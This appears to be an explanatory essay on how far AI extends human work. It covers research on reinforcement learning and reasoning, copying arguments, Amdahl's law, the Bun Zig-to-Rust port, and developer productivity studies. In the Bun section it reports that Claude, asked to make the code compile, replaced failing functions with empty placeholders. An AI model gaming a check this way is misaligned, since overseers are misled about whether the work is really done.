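Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from outcome feedback on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals caught up and usually passed them when both had many attempts. Given enough attempts, the originals could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. In this comparison, outcome feedback mostly made existing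 abilities more dependable, while training a model to copy a stronger model's worked solutions extended the range of problems it could solve.

An obvious objection is that a model with enough attempts can guess. One of their tests was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random 1,024 times would hit the right answer at least once with probability

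$$1-0.999^{1024}\approx0.64.$$

Yue and colleagues read a sample of solutions to the hardest problems and found that the original models had usually reasoned correctly at least once. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass tests. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this stricter count, the trained model kept its lead on recent versions of the same examination even at 1,024 attempts.

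### Can reinforcement learning add something new?

*ProRL*, by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025), suggests that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and other areas. The trained model reliably solved some tasks that the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. On some mathematical tasks where the original had already done well, longer training added little or even reduced the range of problems the model could solve, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

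In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested one way a new ability might arise. They taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on pairs of operations. The model got better at combining three or more, which it had never practised. Training it to copy correct solutions to the same pairs worked much less well. This matters for mathematics because Abreu's model, which learned only by imitation, usually failed to combine facts in one step.

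If Yue and colleagues are right about large models, an AI mathematician's range comes mostly from human writing, and reinforcement learning makes that range usable. If the results of Liu and Yuan apply, the ingredients are still human, but the model learns how to combine them partly from outcomes. The unit distance proof fits either account, because its ingredients were in the literature and the model combined them in a way that people had not pursued.

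The distinction between greater reliability and new ability also matters less for long proofs than pass@k suggests. If a proof needs twenty correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right half the time will complete it about once in a million attempts, while one that is right 95% of the time will complete it in more than a third of attempts. Even if the models differ just in reliability, only the second would produce the proof in a realistic number of attempts.

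None of these experiments used the models that solved the open problems, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about their training to show how much reinforcement learning contributed. OpenAI could test this directly by giving the unit distance problem to versions of its model from before and after reinforcement learning, allowing each the same large number of attempts and checking the proofs automatically. The training data for both versions would have to predate the published solution.

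### Research without an automatic check

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Kirgis and colleagues studied such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result.

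We can't infer from two cases how often agents fail at open-ended research, and the judges may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, we would expect this contrast with mathematics if outcome feedback accounts for much of the models' success, because developers can't score a research paper quickly and reliably.

Failures also take up more of experts' time without an automatic check. Epoch's models could fail on most of their problems without wasting a mathematician's time, because Lean automatically rejected the bad proofs. If one AI-written research paper in twenty were good, an expert might have to read all twenty to find it.

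## Software: one engineer directing many copies

Software is easier to check than most research. A compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many kinds of mistake, and developers write tests of what the finished program does. Software is therefore a good place to examine the argument that an AI only as good as one skilled programmer might still outperform a team of programmers with computers, because its owner can run thousands of copies at once.

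### The argument from copying

Jacob Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, quantified this argument by forecasting the language models of 2030. He expected a model to work about five times as fast as a person thinks, measured in words per minute, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 20 times.

Steinhardt also expected developers to run many copies of a model. Training takes so much computing power that the same computers can afterwards run the model many times over. He estimated that the copies could do 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. These are years of nonstop work, so each equals more than four years of work by a person who works 2,000 hours a year.

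Finally, the copies could share what they learn. If a million copies each spend a day with different users, the developer can combine the resulting changes to their parameters and give them to every copy. Steinhardt estimated that this would amount to about 2,500 years of human experience per day.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025) takes the idea further in *What fully automated firms will look like*. A firm could copy a whole team whose members work well together, and a central model could absorb what every copy had learned, whereas human firms have to hire and train each person separately. Patel assumes AI workers that can do almost anything a person can, and he was 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

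A weaker claim is enough for the argument. Any team used as a baseline has a time limit and a budget, so a system could outperform the team just by doing more work within those limits.

### What more copies can't speed up

Copies can interfere with one another's work. If every worker has to keep up with every other, $n$ workers make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 45 for ten workers and 2,016 for 64. Patel expects identical copies to communicate with almost no misunderstanding, but two copies that edit the same file can still undo each other's work. Dividing a project into separate parts avoids much of this, if the project allows it.

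Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Using more copies, like averaging experts' answers, can remove random errors but not shared ones, and a copy that checks another's work may miss the same bug the first copy missed.

Some steps also can't be hurried, like waiting for crops in the calculation about Daedalus's machines. As in that calculation, the steps that stay slow limit how much faster the whole job can go. This is called Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl.

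Suppose a project takes 100 days, 80 for writing code and 20 for deciding what to build and getting the customer's approval. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, which is 3.6 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so faster coding can make the project at most five times faster.

The 20 days may not stay fixed, though. A team that can build three versions in an afternoon might show them to the customer instead of spending a week discussing which to build.

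Steinhardt expected similar limits. He thought models would be worse than people at some tasks and experiments would still take time and money. His rough guess was that a model could do several days of human work before it needed correcting, so at five times human speed, a person would have to step in every few hours. He expected the largest gains where the work suits the model, needs no slow data collection, and either splits into parts that can be done reliably or has results that a computer can check.

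### Moving Bun to another language

Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it mostly in Zig, a language in which programmers manage much of a program's memory by hand. If they forget to release memory, the program uses more and more of it, and if they release it twice, the program may crash. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes.

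In May 2026 Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to move Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it. Most of the evidence comes from Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which sells the model and bought Bun in December 2025.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude wrote a guide from this discussion, and Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Over the 11 days he ran about 50 workflows, automated loops for jobs such as translating files or fixing failed tests. Typically one copy of Claude wrote the code, two others looked for bugs, and another applied the corrections. At the busiest times, four workflows ran at once with 16 copies each, about 64 in all.

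The copies got in one another's way within two minutes. They were working in the same folder, and some ran commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished changes. Sumner banned those commands and later divided the copies among four folders.

A misunderstanding can spread across many copies, but one instruction can correct them all. When Sumner asked Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders, and many copies may have done this. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

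The copies also all came from the same supplier. Gergely Orosz writes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that American export controls had made the model unavailable when he met Sumner, who didn't want to say much about the project.

### How Sumner checked the result

The new version had over a million lines, far too many for one person to read carefully. The reviewing copies saw only the changes, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote them, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice.

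The compiler was another check. At one stage it reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflows divided among the copies.

The most important check was Bun's existing tests. They are written in TypeScript, a language related to JavaScript, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions. On Linux, the 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner says the workflows didn't skip or delete any tests, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running. On 14 May, after the new version passed on every platform, he made it the main version of the code.

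By 8 July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version but not in the new one. Sumner says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one check in the Zig code also updated a list of files. The Rust version of that check runs only while developers are testing the program, so the list stopped updating in the version for users, and some web projects no longer reloaded correctly. The reviewing copies and the tests both missed this.

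The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. In a test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609. Some of these improvements came from work done after the port, and both bug counts include only bugs noticed so far.

An outside developer, Simon Willison (2026), examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found a version of Bun in it that Bun's developers had not yet released to the public. This supports Sumner's statement that Claude Code had been using the Rust version since 17 June, but it is little help in judging how many bugs remain.

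### A cheaper port or a new project?

At Anthropic's public prices, the model's work up to 14 May would have cost about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. If he is right, the model was cheaper as long as each engineer would have cost more than $55,000 a year. This comparison leaves out Sumner's own time and the work done since.

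At eleven days instead of a year, the port was about 33 times faster. By Amdahl's law, at most 3% of the engineers' year could have been work that the copies didn't speed up. If we instead count the 45 days until Claude Code began using the new version, the port was about eight times faster, although engineers working by hand would also have needed time to test before a release.

The comparison with three engineers is a guess, and it assumes they would have few tools. Sumner wanted the new code to follow the old code closely, so a team might have saved months by first writing an ordinary program to translate the repetitive parts. Nobody has tested how fast a team working that way would be.

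The port was the work of an expert-computer team. Sumner had written the original Bun, which began as his line-by-line translation of another program from Go to Zig. He planned the method, watched the workflows for most of the 11 days, changed their instructions when something went wrong, and decided when the result was good enough. Willison called it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". The project shows how much one expert can do with many copies of a model. We can't tell from it what the copies would have done without him, or how much of Claude's skill came from imitating programmers and how much from outcome feedback.

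Programmers have moved software between languages for decades, and the port was a cheaper, faster version of that work. But Sumner says that without AI, "We never would've done that." He objected mainly to going a year without bug fixes, security fixes or new features, rather than to paying the engineers. A cheap system that took a year would not have solved this problem, so running many copies at once mattered more than the price.

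Without AI, nobody would have begun this project for Bun, much as eBay's sellers would not have paid translators for most of their listings. The project was also unusually well suited to many copies of an AI, because the old program showed what the new one should do, the tests already existed, and most of the files could be translated separately.

### More pull requests at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied more ordinary work at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the code.

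The researchers had data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, they used the same kind of comparison as the eBay study, with developers in place of countries:

$$\log y_{it}=\alpha_i+\gamma_t+\beta A_{it}+\delta\log(1+C_{i,t-1})+\varepsilon_{it}.$$

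Here $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests that developer $i$ wrote in month $t$. $A_{it}$ is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 if not, and $C_{i,t-1}$ is the number of lines AI had written for them by the end of the previous month. The other terms serve the same purpose as before.

Starting to use AI added 0.11 to the logarithm of output, an increase in output of about 12%, and accumulated use added about 0.27 by April 2026. Together they multiply output by $e^{0.38}$, or about 1.46.

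The study gives good evidence that developers produced more pull requests as they used more AI. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the company didn't assign AI at random and productive developers may use it more. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI estimated that adoption increased pull requests by an average of 14% and 18%, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

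The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the count doesn't measure whether the extra code was useful. The company also had many new projects and didn't limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

Much of the extra work fell on reviewers. The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review took over much of the work. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but slower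 damage to the code might not show up yet.

### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They studied three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises as they work, and agents that work alone. The table shows their estimates of the combined effect of adopting all three.

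| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Lines of code may have increased partly because AI tends to write longer code, but that wouldn't explain why commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The release figure includes no contribution from agents that work alone, because they can't issue releases. The gap is still large for supervised agents, which raised commits by 109% and releases by 20%.

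Demirer and colleagues think people at the later stages are holding back the gains. In their model, if output at one stage rises by a factor $A$ and people put the same effort into the next stage as before, output there rises by a factor of

$$\left(\theta A^{-3}+1-\theta\right)^{-1/3}.$$

The paper estimates $\theta$ at 0.75 from the results for autocomplete. The exponents come from its estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for human work at the next stage. With these values, even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%. After the five stages between lines of code and releases, the gain would be about 9%.

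This limit is much lower than the one in the Amdahl example because people in the model can't shift the time they save on coding to reviewing and releasing. In practice they would probably shift some of it. AI can also help with the later stages, as supervised agents seem to do. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and treat its estimates as suggestive.

To estimate the effects in the table, the researchers matched each new user of AI with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. This avoids comparing AI users with people who were also using AI without the researchers knowing. Developers may adopt tools when they are about to be busy, so the researchers ran the same test on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, had an effect of about 23%. Busy periods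 therefore probably don't fully explain the effects of AI, but the design can't rule out other changes between the two years. The study also counts releases without measuring their contents, so it would miss a team that put twice as many improvements into each monthly release.

The researchers then looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not risen in any. These trends have no comparison group, so they can't show what would have happened without AI. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found the good ones yet.

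The GitHub data also offer some support for Steinhardt's point about shared learning. Among developers who adopted Claude Code soon after its release, the effect on commits was fairly steady until Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, and then rose sharply. Anthropic had to train the better model only once for every user to benefit. He and colleagues found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, but they couldn't separate the effect of use from that of improvements in the models.

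The work left after the code was written helps explain why these results differ from the Bun port's. Bun already had millions of users who wanted the same program with fewer crashes. The maker of a new app has to find out what people want, and extra copies of a programmer don't make customers decide any faster. Patel accepts that even a fully automated firm would need profits and losses to judge whether its plans were working.
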